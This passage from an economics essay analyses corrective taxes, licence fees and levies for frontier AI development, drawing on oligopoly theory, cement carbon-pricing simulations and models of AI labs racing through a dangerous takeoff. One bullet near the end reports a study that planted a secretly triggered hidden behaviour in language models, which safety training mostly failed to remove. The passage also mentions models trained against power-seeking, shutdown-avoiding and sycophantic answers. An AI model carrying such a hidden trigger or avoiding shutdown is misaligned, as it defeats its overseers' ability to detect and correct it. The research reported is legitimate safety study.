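| Concave: P = 70 − Q²/120 | about $27 | 31 | 28 |
| Straight line: P = 100 − Q | $20 | 40 | 20 |
| Convex: P = 160 − 2√(60Q) | about $15 | 45 | 19 |

*Optimal Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Market Structure* (Lee, 1999) showed that, for general demand curves, the best tax can be below, equal to or above the harm, depending on the curvature of demand. *Environmental-Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market-Structure* (Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas, 1995) had already found that a tax above the harm can be best when firms are free to enter. Demand for AI may well be convex, with a few businesses willing to pay a great deal and many people willing to pay a little. If so, and if entry is free, the best tax on AI sales would be somewhat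 below the harm, though much closer to it than the monopoly rule implies.

Larger firms may also pollute more per unit of output. If a kiln's smoke grew with the cube of its output, a tax of any size on pallets would leave the town's total smoke unchanged under the concave demand curve, because the growth of the remaining kilns would exactly offset the closures. If smoke grew faster than the cube, the tax would increase total smoke. Dennis Carlton and Glenn Loury pointed out in 1980 that when harm depends on how firms divide up the output, a tax per unit generally can't produce the best long-run outcome without a lump-sum charge or payment alongside it. For AI, the concern would be that a tax on sales would leave fewer developers, each training larger and more dangerous models.

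### What a whole number of firms does to the rule

The number of kilns must be a whole number, which matters a great deal when there are only two or three firms. In the straight-line example, a tax of just $1 closes the third kiln. The other two then sell about 53 pallets between them at $47, and welfare is $973, compared with $800 under the "best" tax of $20. A $21 tax closes the second kiln too and leaves welfare at $935. Between these closures, each extra dollar of tax lowers welfare.

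Formulas that treat the number of firms as continuous are a fair guide for a market of 50 kilns but much less reliable for two or three leading AI developers. With so few firms, it matters most whether the tax makes one of them give up, and a regulator is unlikely to know that in advance.

The $1 tax also raises each remaining kiln's profit from zero to $293 a day, so these kilns would have good reason to lobby for it. Schoonbeek and de Vries (2008) identified conditions under which an environmental tax suits both the government and the established firm and reduces competition. Simpson's duopoly paper gives a reason to be wary when a firm and the government agree on a tax. If one of the two firms would prefer some positive tax to none, then at the rate it likes best, raising the tax further reduces the combined gains of buyers and sellers, so only the reduction in harm can justify a higher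 rate.

A licence fee limits the number of kilns more directly. If the town charges $500 a day to operate and doesn't tax bricks, only one kiln opens. It sells 40 pallets, and welfare is $1,200, which is 50% more than under the $20 tax. The discussion-paper version of Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas's *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* similarly finds that a licence fee combined with an emission tax below the harm can do better than a single tax above it.

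Park and Lee (2010), in *Two-Part Tax for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Entry*, showed that a tax on output combined with an entry fee can reach the best possible result. In the brick town, the tax would be negative, a subsidy of $40 a pallet, and the fee would be $2,400 a day. One kiln would then sell 60 pallets, the fee would cover the subsidy, the owner would keep $800, and welfare would be $1,400.

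Like the earlier pairing of a subsidy and a fee, this only works if the town knows the market well. If it set the fee above $3,200, no bricks would be made. Restricting entry also makes sense here only because all bricks are alike and the smoke depends only on how many pallets the town buys. The example doesn't show whether having fewer AI developers would be safer.

### Carbon prices and American cement

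The most detailed evidence on taxing a concentrated polluting industry comes from cement. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied what carbon pricing would do to American cement makers. The industry resembles the brick town because cement is heavy and cheap, so plants sell mostly to nearby customers and a handful of firms supply each region. Making a tonne of cement releases close to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Coastal regions also import cement by ship, and foreign plants wouldn't pay an American carbon price.

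No one had imposed the tax they studied, so the results come from simulation. An earlier draft under the same title, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), describes the method. They used records from 1980 to 2006 to estimate demand, production costs, and the cost of opening, expanding and closing plants. In their model, firms in each regional market decide every year whether to enter, leave or change capacity, and then choose how much to produce, as in Cournot competition. They ran the model for 30 years with and without a carbon price and compared welfare, counting the damage from imported cement as well as from American plants.

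*Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, Microeconomic Insights' summary of the published study, reports that when the carbon price equalled the harm from a ton of carbon, all four policy designs the study compared lowered welfare if that harm was below $40. The design equivalent to a plain carbon tax did worst, lowering welfare by $18 billion when the harm was $30 a ton. Cement firms closed plants or let them shrink, the remaining owners held a larger share of each market, and equally dirty imports replaced much of the lost production.

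A tax below the full harm could still help when the harm was large enough. At $45 of harm a ton, the best tax was $5 in coastal markets and $15 inland. Imports barely affect the inland markets, so most of the $30 gap there comes from market power. On the coast, a matching charge on the carbon in imports raised the best tax from $5 to $25. Coastal markets are more competitive, so their best tax was higher than the inland one once imports were charged too. In the 2013 draft, the best tax at $21 of harm a ton was zero under every design.

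The study also found that the welfare loss depended heavily on whether firms could close or shrink plants. In the draft, when Fowlie and colleagues held each firm's capacity fixed, a carbon price of $21 had almost no effect on welfare, because most plants were running near full capacity and kept doing so. When firms could close or shrink plants, the loss was $18.7 billion.

In the brick town, a closure raised welfare because it saved the $400 a day it cost to keep the kiln open. Closing a cement plant can't recover its main fixed cost, which is the money spent building it. The 2013 model also leaves out the fixed cost of running a plant, because the data didn't allow an estimate. It therefore misses the kind of saving that made closure worthwhile in the brick town, and the simulation probably overstates the damage from exit. The simulation also leaves out switching to cleaner fuel and capturing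 the carbon, which makes the policies look more expensive, according to the draft.

Entry into cement is also rare. In the records, 12 plants opened and 51 closed over about 25 years. Excess entry is therefore a less natural concern than it would be in a market with free entry.

Frontier AI falls between the two cases. Money spent on a data centre, like money spent on a cement plant, is gone once the building and chips are in place, although another company can use the chips. But a developer must keep paying for new training runs to stay at the frontier, and if it gives up, it saves the full cost of the next one. A tax that drove out a developer would therefore save more than one that closed a cement plant. The saving would be smaller if a rival hired the developer's staff, rented its chips and trained a larger model in its place.

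There are other reasons to be careful with the cement results. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the gains from a full corrective tax would probably be much larger than the losses from market power. Fowlie and colleagues found the opposite for cement at low carbon values, but their estimates also show that this reverses when the harm is high enough. Their result also depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. They estimated that a 1% rise in the price of cement cuts sales by about 2%, a stronger response than most other studies of the industry had found, and they described the figure as imprecise.

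Over a longer period, pollution limits may also change how firms compete. *Environmental Policy and Endogenous Market Structure*, by Annicchiarico, Correani and Di Dio, models an economy in which a cap on emissions gradually tightens. The number of firms falls at first and later rises above its starting point, but markups go up, so households pay part of the cost of compliance. This theoretical result has no direct bearing on AI, but it suggests that counting firms is a poor way to judge whether a tax has weakened competition, since the model eventually has both more firms and higher markups.

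### The chip supplier's markup as a private charge on compute

Other firms in the AI supply chain also have market power. Suppose competition leaves the kilns with no markup, but one company owns the only clay pit. Digging the clay for a pallet of bricks costs $10, and a kiln's other costs are $10. The pit's owner makes the most profit by charging $50 for that clay, so a pallet sells for $60 and builders buy 40 pallets. The price and output are the same as under the brick monopoly, although no kiln has market power. The owner's $40 markup acts as a private charge on every pallet, and if the smoke from each pallet does $40 of harm, the markup already holds output at the best level.

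If the smoke does $60 of harm, the best tax on clay is $40, because the pit's owner then lowers its markup to $20 and the two together equal the harm. Markups at different stages also add up. With three Cournot kilns, no fixed costs and no tax, the pit would still charge $40 above cost and the kilns would add $10, so the town would need no tax until the harm passed $50.

Nvidia is somewhat like the pit's owner. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its gross margin was about 75%, so three-quarters of its revenue was left after paying for what it sold. At that margin, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs Nvidia about $10,000, and the buyer pays a private charge of $30,000, or 300% of cost. Nvidia pays for research out of this markup, as a developer pays for training out of its own. Part of the $10,000 is also markup, because Nvidia buys its chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer,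 which sells well above cost too.

A developer that bought 100,000 such chips would pay $3 billion more than they cost to make. That markup equals the chips' expected harm if they raise the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by about one in 33,000 over their working lives. On this argument, only someone who thinks the added risk is higher than that has a reason to tax the chips.

A public tax would partly replace the private charge. In the clay example, each dollar of tax raises the price the kilns pay by 50 cents, and the other 50 cents comes out of the pit's profit. If chips are so scarce that Nvidia sells every one it can get made, a modest tax would only move money to the treasury, as it would with kilns that can't meet demand.

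Even so, a tax could do some things that Nvidia's markup doesn't. Google avoids the markup on the AI chips it designs itself, but a tax on computing could cover those chips too. A government could also base its rate on the danger, whereas Nvidia sets its price by what buyers will pay. The markup also depends on Nvidia's market power, which may not last. If competition from AMD and from the cloud companies' own chips cut the price of the $40,000 chip to $20,000, the markup would fall from $30,000 to $10,000. Each chip would be just as dangerous, so the corrective tax on it should then be $20,000 higher.

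## How a race changes what a corrective tax has to correct

So far the kilns have sold the same bricks every day, so a tax could change only how many they sold. An AI developer also chooses how fast to build its next model, and much of the danger may depend on that choice. A firm with market power sells too little, but the hope of winning that power makes a firm develop too fast. A tax that suits one of these choices can be badly wrong for the other.

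Suppose the owners of the three kilns without fixed costs, which earn $400 a day each, are racing to perfect a new brick. Costs and demand are as before, but the first to succeed will win the whole market and earn $1,600 a day, while the other two will earn nothing. Suppose also that hurried research is dangerous, because experimental kilns sometimes explode and burn down nearby houses. Buchanan's argument still applies to the winner's sales, but the $40 markup behind it is also what the owners are racing for. The larger the markup, the more risk each owner will take to win.

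Barnett's rule for a tax on sales subtracts the markup from the harm. Making the same subtraction from a tax on hasty research would adjust it in the wrong direction, because that tax has to cover the harm that speed does to others plus any part of the firm's reward for speed that is only a rival's loss.

Rivalry matters more here than the markup. A monopolist with no rival in sight can take its time, and may even improve its bricks too slowly, because buyers keep part of the gain from a better brick.

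### Patent races

Economists have studied this kind of rivalry as a patent race. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumes that several identical firms spend money on research, that more spending raises a firm's chance of success at any moment, and that the first to succeed takes the whole prize. For a given number of firms, each one spends more than would be best for the firms together, because part of its spending steals business from the others by raising its chance of winning at their expense.

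Suppose two kiln companies are racing for a patent worth $100 million, and the interest rate is 5% a year. A research budget of $1 million a year gives a company roughly a 10% chance of success each year, and doubling that chance takes four times the budget. If the companies set their budgets to maximize their combined profit, each spends $1.8 million a year and the expected wait for the patent is about 3.7 years. If each maximizes its own profit instead, each spends $12.1 million a year, the expected wait falls to about 1.4 years, and their combined expected profit falls from $73 million to $61 million.

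In this example a kiln stops paying as soon as somebody wins, as firms do in Lee and Wilde (1980), *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*. Adding a third kiln would raise each kiln's spending to $16.4 million a year. Loury instead had firms pay for all their research at the start. With the same figures and a single upfront payment, a third kiln lowers each kiln's spending from $12.4 million to $10.8 million, though the patent still arrives sooner because more kilns are competing. AI developers do some of both, since they commit to compute years ahead but also pay for training runs they could cancel. So the theory doesn't settle whether one more rival makes each developer faster. In both versions, though, the firms spend more than is good for them as a group.

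Finishing early may still be good for everybody else. Loury left out the public's gain from an invention beyond what the winner earns, and builders who get a better brick two years sooner might gain far more than the $12 million the kilns waste. A patent race is therefore an argument for a tax only if speed also does some harm.

### A race through a dangerous period

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, adds that harm. In the paper, three frontier developers ("labs") race through a takeoff period that starts when an AI model can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. The safety share stays at 5%, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research.

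At a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the share to 25% lengthens it to only about 22 months, because halving the compute slows research by less than a third. Compute also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan models the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Using a capable model adds hazard every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows, adds hazard with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's main case, H is 1.39 at full speed, so the chance is 75%.

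Slowing down lets the labs learn more about safety before each new level of capability, but it also exposes them to the hazard at each level for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in H from one more month of delay. At a 50% research share, V is 8.3% a month, so a month's delay cuts H by 0.083 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. In the main case, V is lower when the labs are already slow, because less hazard is left to remove. If safety research taught the labs nothing, V would be negative in this model, and a tax on speed would make a catastrophe more likely.

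The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and each month by which a lab arrives before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much timing matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. The prize is half of the labs' combined value at the end, a share Gan calls π. Each lab keeps the rest of its value whoever wins. Future value is discounted at r = 0.25% a month.

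Now let one of N labs consider arriving a month earlier while the others keep their pace. Measured as a share of what the lab stands to own, its stake:

- It gains r from having its value sooner.
- It gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning.
- It loses V/N, because its own work produces only one Nth of the industry's hazard.

The lab speeds up until the gains equal the loss. Multiplying through by N gives the racing condition:

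V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If one rule set the same research share for every lab, they would all arrive together and nobody's odds would change. All of the hazard would count, and the best share for the labs as a group would satisfy

V = r

With three labs, the first condition is 8.3% a month and the second is 0.25%. Racing labs therefore accept a month's delay only if it removes at least 33 times as much hazard as they would require if they decided together. Under the common rule, the research share falls from 50% to 0.06%, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to 69, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

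The 69 months come from labs doing almost no capability research for years, which is hard to imagine any government enforcing. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

The racing condition differs from the common rule because of two forces, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality. The hazard externality is the part of the risk from a lab's speed that falls on others, here only on the other labs. Gan removes the forces one at a time for two levels of risk at full speed, refitting the model each time.

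| | Research share, 75% risk at full speed | Chance of catastrophe | Research share, 25% risk at full speed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Contest removed | 0.33% | 12% | 5.2% | about 10% |
| Hazard externality removed | 3.1% | 33% | 3.1% | about 8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% | 0.72% | 4% |

In the 75% case, removing the contest before the hazard externality closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes 39%, and the average of the two is 65%. In the 25% case, the figures are 69%, 20% and 44%.

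The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. The racing condition multiplies the lab's private gain from a month by N, and most of that gain comes from the contest. Removing the contest shrinks the gain, while removing the hazard externality removes the factor of N. Either change alone reduces speed a lot, so whichever is made first accounts for most of the total reduction.

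The 91% is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would put exactly half their compute into research, which meant the contest had to account for whatever discounting and the hazard externality did not. The firmer finding is that, in both cases, neither the contest nor the hazard externality alone would keep the labs at that speed. At the lower level of risk, the hazard externality explains the larger part on average.

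Gan also finds that open source could remove both forces. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would change the date and hazard for the whole industry. The labs would then choose the common rule's pace on their own. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

### Where the numbers come from

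These numbers are scenario assumptions, as Gan says. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. So does the fall in risk from 75% to 40% under government oversight, which Gan uses to set how quickly safety research reduces risk. The 50% research share, the size of the prize and the growth of compute are also assumptions. The paper does not estimate how dangerous any actual lab is.

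The calibration fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Discounting and the hazard externality alone then push the labs' chosen share past 50%, so no contest, however weak, can bring it to 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Gan's own figure assumes a full-speed takeoff and should be higher than an overall estimate, but a reader who shares the researchers' view would find little use for the split between the two forces. The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.

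The paper has other limits:

- Each lab fixes its research share at the start, so it can't react to a rival's lead or to an early accident.
- Safety spending is fixed, and the labs' revenue from customers during the takeoff period doesn't enter their decision.
- The danger ends when the takeoff period does.
- Compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, safety research doesn't get faster as total compute grows, and foreign rivals are missing.
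- The industry's hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, an assumption behind Gan's result that more labs make each one race harder.
- Numerical checks support the equilibria that Gan reports, but they don't prove that there are no others.

The common rule is also the best one when only the labs' interests count. It does not account for consumers, who may want better AI sooner, or for everyone else's losses in a catastrophe.

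### The missing tax

Gan doesn't propose a tax, but the same conditions show how large one would have to be. (The calculation is not in the paper.) Suppose each lab pays a levy for each month by which it arrives earlier, equal to a share ℓ of its stake. The levy joins the hazard on the cost side of the lab's decision:

V/N + ℓ = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

The labs as a group do best when V = r. Substituting r for V and rearranging gives

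ℓ = (N − 1)(r + κπ)/N

For three labs, the levy is two-thirds of 4%, or about 2.7% of a lab's stake for each month. Business stealing accounts for 2.5 points, and the hazard that the lab imposes on its two rivals accounts for the other 0.2. The hazard part is small because the formula uses the hazard at the slow, coordinated pace. At racing speed, a lab that arrives a month earlier imposes a hazard on its two rivals worth 5.5% of a stake in total. A regulator who set the levy from the harm visible during the race would therefore charge 8%, three times the formula's rate. The same mistake is possible with Barnett's rule.

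The levy should also stop at a target date, which is 69 months in the main case. Without one, a lab would save 2.7% of its stake with each month of delay and lose only 0.25% to discounting, so it might do best never to finish. With a target date, a rate above 2.7% does no harm in the model, but the regulator has to know the right date, and the levy becomes very close to a direct limit on speed. The levy would also have to apply to every lab, since Gan finds that restraint by one lab achieves only part of what a common rule does.

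Anthropic's listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. If that is its stake, the levy is $40 billion a month, more than its revenue for two quarters. A lab with that stake that ignored the levy and finished in 18 months would be 51 months early and owe about $2 trillion, more than its whole stake. Its investors might fund a 10% larger compute bill, but they could hardly treat a levy of this size as a fee for carrying on.

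A corrective tax also has to cover harm to outsiders, because the levy only makes the three labs behave as a single owner of all three would. At the common rule's pace, one lab arriving a month earlier raises the chance of catastrophe by about 0.08 percentage points. If a catastrophe would cost outsiders $100 trillion, their expected loss from that month is about $80 billion, twice the levy on a lab worth $1.5 trillion.

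But delay also postpones outsiders' gains from AI. If all three labs slow by another month at that pace, outsiders avoid about $250 billion in expected harm but lose a month of the benefits of finished AI. The two are equal if finished AI would be worth $3 trillion a year to outsiders, which is under 3% of world output. If it would be worth less, the takeoff period should last longer than 69 months and the tax should be higher than the levy. If it would be worth much more, 69 months is too long. The harm from a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far more than $100 trillion, which would favour a slower pace.

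### Why sharing the catastrophe does not end the race

If AI destroyed the world, it would destroy its developers too. Some people conclude that developers would race dangerously only if they did not understand the risk. If that is right, research into the risk would do more good than a tax.

Gan's labs are a counterexample, because they know the risk exactly and lose everything in a catastrophe, yet still choose a speed that carries a 75% chance of one. At that speed, the gain from a month's head start and the loss from the added hazard each equal 2.75% of a lab's stake. Each lab counts only its own share of the loss and ignores the losses to the other labs and to everybody outside the industry.

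*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe causes every player the same loss, whoever triggers it. If a rival will go ahead anyway, a firm that waits gets no protection from the catastrophe and also gives up the prize. The firm's expected loss from the catastrophe is then the same whether it goes ahead or waits, so a higher risk doesn't deter it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) even though reaching it has a negative expected value.

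The cancellation depends on no firm being able to affect the total risk. With three labs of similar size, each presumably contributes a sizeable part of that risk, so Gan's version, in which a lab takes some of the risk into account but not enough, seems closer to the truth.

Developers' public statements fit this account. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everybody paused, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, Leo Gao, making the same case for coordination. Such statements are easy to make, but people who thought the shared danger was enough to restrain each firm would not need to call for coordination.

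### When fear of disaster is enough

The objection holds for some races. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that, unlike Gan's labs, can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a proportional rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

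The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds. The hazard here is a constant rate that stands in for the rising danger of a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a joint pace in step with safety.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, either outcome can sustain itself.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can sustain itself and perpetual racing cannot.

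The thresholds differ because a firm gives up less when its rival slows down too. A firm that slows down alone gives up the α it would gain from its own progress. If both firms agree to slow down, each also avoids the β it would lose to the other's progress, so it gives up only α − β.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half the top speed, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. Two evenly matched firms are each 16% better off if both keep pace with safety forever than if both race forever. But if a firm with a small lead faces a rival who always races, it gets 0.340 times its initial profit by slowing down and 0.345 times by continuing to race. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to, although both would be better off if neither did.

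In that middle range, a tax only has to make endless racing unattractive, not offset a firm's whole private gain from speed. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's condition implies that a levy that rose with capability and cut α from 2 to just under 1.8 would be enough, because (1 − g)α would then be below 0.9. (This calculation isn't theirs either.) A flat tax on profits would not work, because it leaves the proportional gain from capability unchanged. The firms might still need help to settle on the slower pace, but the tax would no longer have to keep them there.

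In Gan's main case, labs have no such second outcome. Which model is the better guide depends largely on whether developers can see each other slow down and do the same. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models for a time before releasing them. When the hazard is in the middle range, a firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival reacts, and pacing breaks down if the delay is long enough. When the hazard is above the upper threshold, pacing continues however long the delay is.

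Fudenberg and Koh found a similar danger in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), in which two firms decide when to stop developing for good. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, fear of disaster limits how far they go, though they can still go further than a firm without an active rival would. With the parameters from one of their examples, the lone firm stops after 1.9 units of development time, while two rivals can go as far as 3.5. If the firms split the market evenly whatever their technology, both limits fall to 1.0. But if the firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. If they strongly suspect that the rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

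Firms can also be too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience. A tax on early deployment would make the second problem worse. Their model is about when firms put AI on the market, but a developer can delay a release while racing ahead in the lab.

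Secrecy is also an obstacle to the levy, because a tax office can't easily charge a lab based on the month it reaches some level of capability if only the lab knows when that happened. A working tax on speed would have to fall on something outsiders can measure, and the obvious candidate is compute.

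## Taxes on compute and fines for unsafe work in models of safety and speed

A tax on compute would also fall on safety work, because developers need chips to test a model for dangerous behaviour, train that behaviour out, and monitor the model once customers have it. Suppose the kilns in the brick town made their smoke filters from the same clay as their bricks. A tax on clay would reduce the number of bricks but also make filters more expensive, so the town could end up with more smoke or less.

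### When dearer compute makes a race safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race between developers in this position. Each developer buys compute at a common price and divides it between performance (Xp) and safety (Xs). Two formulas give the results:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

p is the performance of the developer's system, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive compute is. One per cent more performance compute raises performance by β%, and one per cent more safety compute raises the odds by α%. One per cent more performance lowers the odds by θ%, so the exponent θ measures the trade-off between safety and speed. θ could be zero or negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which customers won't buy unless it is safe.

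A developer's chance of winning the prize is its share of total performance. If anyone causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize, and each developer may also bear a further loss.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction words this condition the wrong way round, but its formulas and examples agree with this version.)

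To see where the condition comes from, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles all its compute. The extra safety compute multiplies s by about 1.41. Performance also rises by a factor of 1.41, which makes safety harder:

- If θ is 1.5, the better performance divides s by 1.68, and s ends up at about 0.84 times its old value.
- If θ is 0.5, the better performance divides s by only 1.19, and s ends up at about 1.19 times its old value.

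A tax on compute makes developers buy less compute, which raises safety when θ is 1.5 and lowers safety when θ is 0.5.

Developers also change how they divide their compute, which weakens the effect. Suppose there are two of them, each with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, and a disaster costs them only the prize. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is then 19%. If θ is 1.5 and a tax doubles the price of compute, each developer buys about half as much, because the prize is the same size and each still spends about the same amount of money on winning it. With an unchanged split, the odds would rise from 9 to about 10.6. But the developers cut the share that goes to safety from 22% to 20%, since they are now safer anyway, and the odds rise only to 9.9. The chance of a disaster falls from 19% to 17.5%. If θ is 0.5, the same tax raises it to 21%. (These figures, and the others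 below that apply the model to two developers, are not in the paper.)

A compute tax thus has only a weak effect here, even when it helps. At θ = 1.5, the tax would have to make compute about 160 times as expensive to give each developer a 95% chance of causing no disaster.

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically rather than proving them. They computed the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held for every one. The claim above held both when any developer could cause a disaster and when only the winner could. Developers can't enter or leave the race, so the model can't show whether a tax would reduce their number. The condition also applies only when all developers pay the same price, and charging them different prices has other effects.

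Timing also has no effect in the model, where performance decides who wins. In Gan's main case, however, delay lowers the risk, so a compute tax could help by slowing developers down even if it lowered s.

### Which side of the condition frontier AI is on

Researchers can test the condition if it is stated in terms of how fast safety compute has to grow. To keep the odds constant as its performance compute Xp grows, a developer has to increase its safety compute in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α). If the exponent is above 1, safety compute has to grow faster than performance compute, and a uniform tax on compute helps. If it is below 1, the tax does harm.

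*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured something close to this exponent using public data on small language models that sort text, for example into spam and ordinary mail. Researchers had attacked these models with altered text and then trained them to resist. The compute needed to bring the attackers' success rate down to 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. Doubling a model's size doubled the compute needed to build it but raised the compute needed to protect it by only about 52%.

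Canale then ran a second study on a family of open models from Alibaba with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The exponent was 0.48 for training a model not to choose answers that favour seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and −0.05 for training it not to choose false answers. For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user thinks, the estimate was 0.89, or 0.83 with extra runs, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a value above 1.

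All these estimates are below 1. Taken at face value, they put AI on the side of the condition where a uniform compute tax lowers safety, and where a subsidy for compute would raise it. There are several reasons not to take them at face value:

- The exponents rise with size. Canale's rough estimates for the largest model are close to 1 for both false answers and power-seeking ones, and frontier models are probably larger still.
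- Canale also planted a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger set off. When the trainers did not know the trigger, safety training removed the behaviour in only one of five model sizes, so there was no exponent to estimate. Hidden behaviour of this kind is closer to what people fear from frontier AI than a wrong answer to a quiz question.
- The studies count how often a model misbehaves, but not how much damage it does. A more capable model may do far more harm with the same fault, and θ in Jensen and colleagues' model has to cover that too.

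The spam data came from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). At every model size in that study, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did, although larger models might give defenders the advantage in the long run.

Canale makes no claim about frontier models, and the evidence on them is inconclusive. The exponent is probably below 1 for everyday faults, but nobody has measured it for faults that could lead to a catastrophe. A government that taxed all compute to make AI safer would therefore be guessing whether the tax would make it safer or less safe.

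The share of compute that developers give to safety doesn't settle it either. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. In Jensen and colleagues' model, with two identical developers, α equal to β and only the prize at stake, a developer would choose 6% if its own chance of causing a disaster were about 3%. A low share may mean that a developer thinks the danger is small, or that it is leaving most of the danger to others.

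OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure covers monitoring, not research. If monitoring continues to need a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors, and is equally effective on stronger models, the exponent for this kind of safety is exactly 1, and a uniform tax on compute would not affect safety of this kind.

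### Penalties and rewards for conduct

A government could instead charge developers for working unsafely, whatever inputs they use. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, studied penalties and rewards in a race over many rounds. In each round, a team works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is cheaper and, in their main example, 1.5 times as fast, but it may cause a disaster in which the unsafe team loses everything. Teams tend to copy the behaviour of more successful teams.

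When the prize is large, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

- Below 33%, two unsafe teams do better on average than two safe ones, because they finish sooner.
- Between 33% and 78%, two safe teams do better, but unsafe work spreads anyway. An unsafe team facing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster. At a risk of 50%, this pays it 1.5 times what it would get by working safely too.
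- Above 78%, safe work spreads without any help.

In this model, a safe team penalises an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows the safe team somewhat. In the middle range, penalties generally reduce unsafe work even when the punisher loses as much speed as the rival. If a penalty is strong enough to halt the unsafe team, safe work is favoured over the whole range, even if the punisher is halted too.

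A reward speeds up a safe rival but again sets back the giver. Rewards usually do less than penalties, because a team that gives them always does worse than a safe team that doesn't, so few teams keep giving them. Rewards work better than penalties only when they set the giver back a lot and speed up the rival by much more.

Below 33%, however, a cheap and effective penalty suppresses unsafe work that the teams would be better off doing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, which rewards don't cause. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when a technology's risk is unknown, and that penalties are better once the risk is clearly high.

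A government fine doesn't slow the safe team, so it resembles the effective penalties in this model that barely slow the team imposing them and lead to over-regulation. But the 33% risk threshold assumes that a disaster hurts only the team that causes it. If it also hurts rivals and the public, speed stops being worthwhile at a much lower risk, and a fine would over-regulate across a much smaller range of risks. The advice to start with rewards therefore suits a race to market a new drug or gadget better than a race in which one team's mistake could kill people everywhere.

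*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a later experiment on the same kind of race, gives payoffs that can be used to calculate how large a fine would need to be. Two players who always work safely earn 59 points each. A player who always works unsafely against a safe one earns 121.6 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, while the safe player earns 5.4. If both are unsafe, each earns 68 points multiplied by that chance. If these are the only two strategies, mutual safety is stable only when the risk of disaster is at least 51.5%, and mutual unsafe work is stable until the risk reaches 92.1%.

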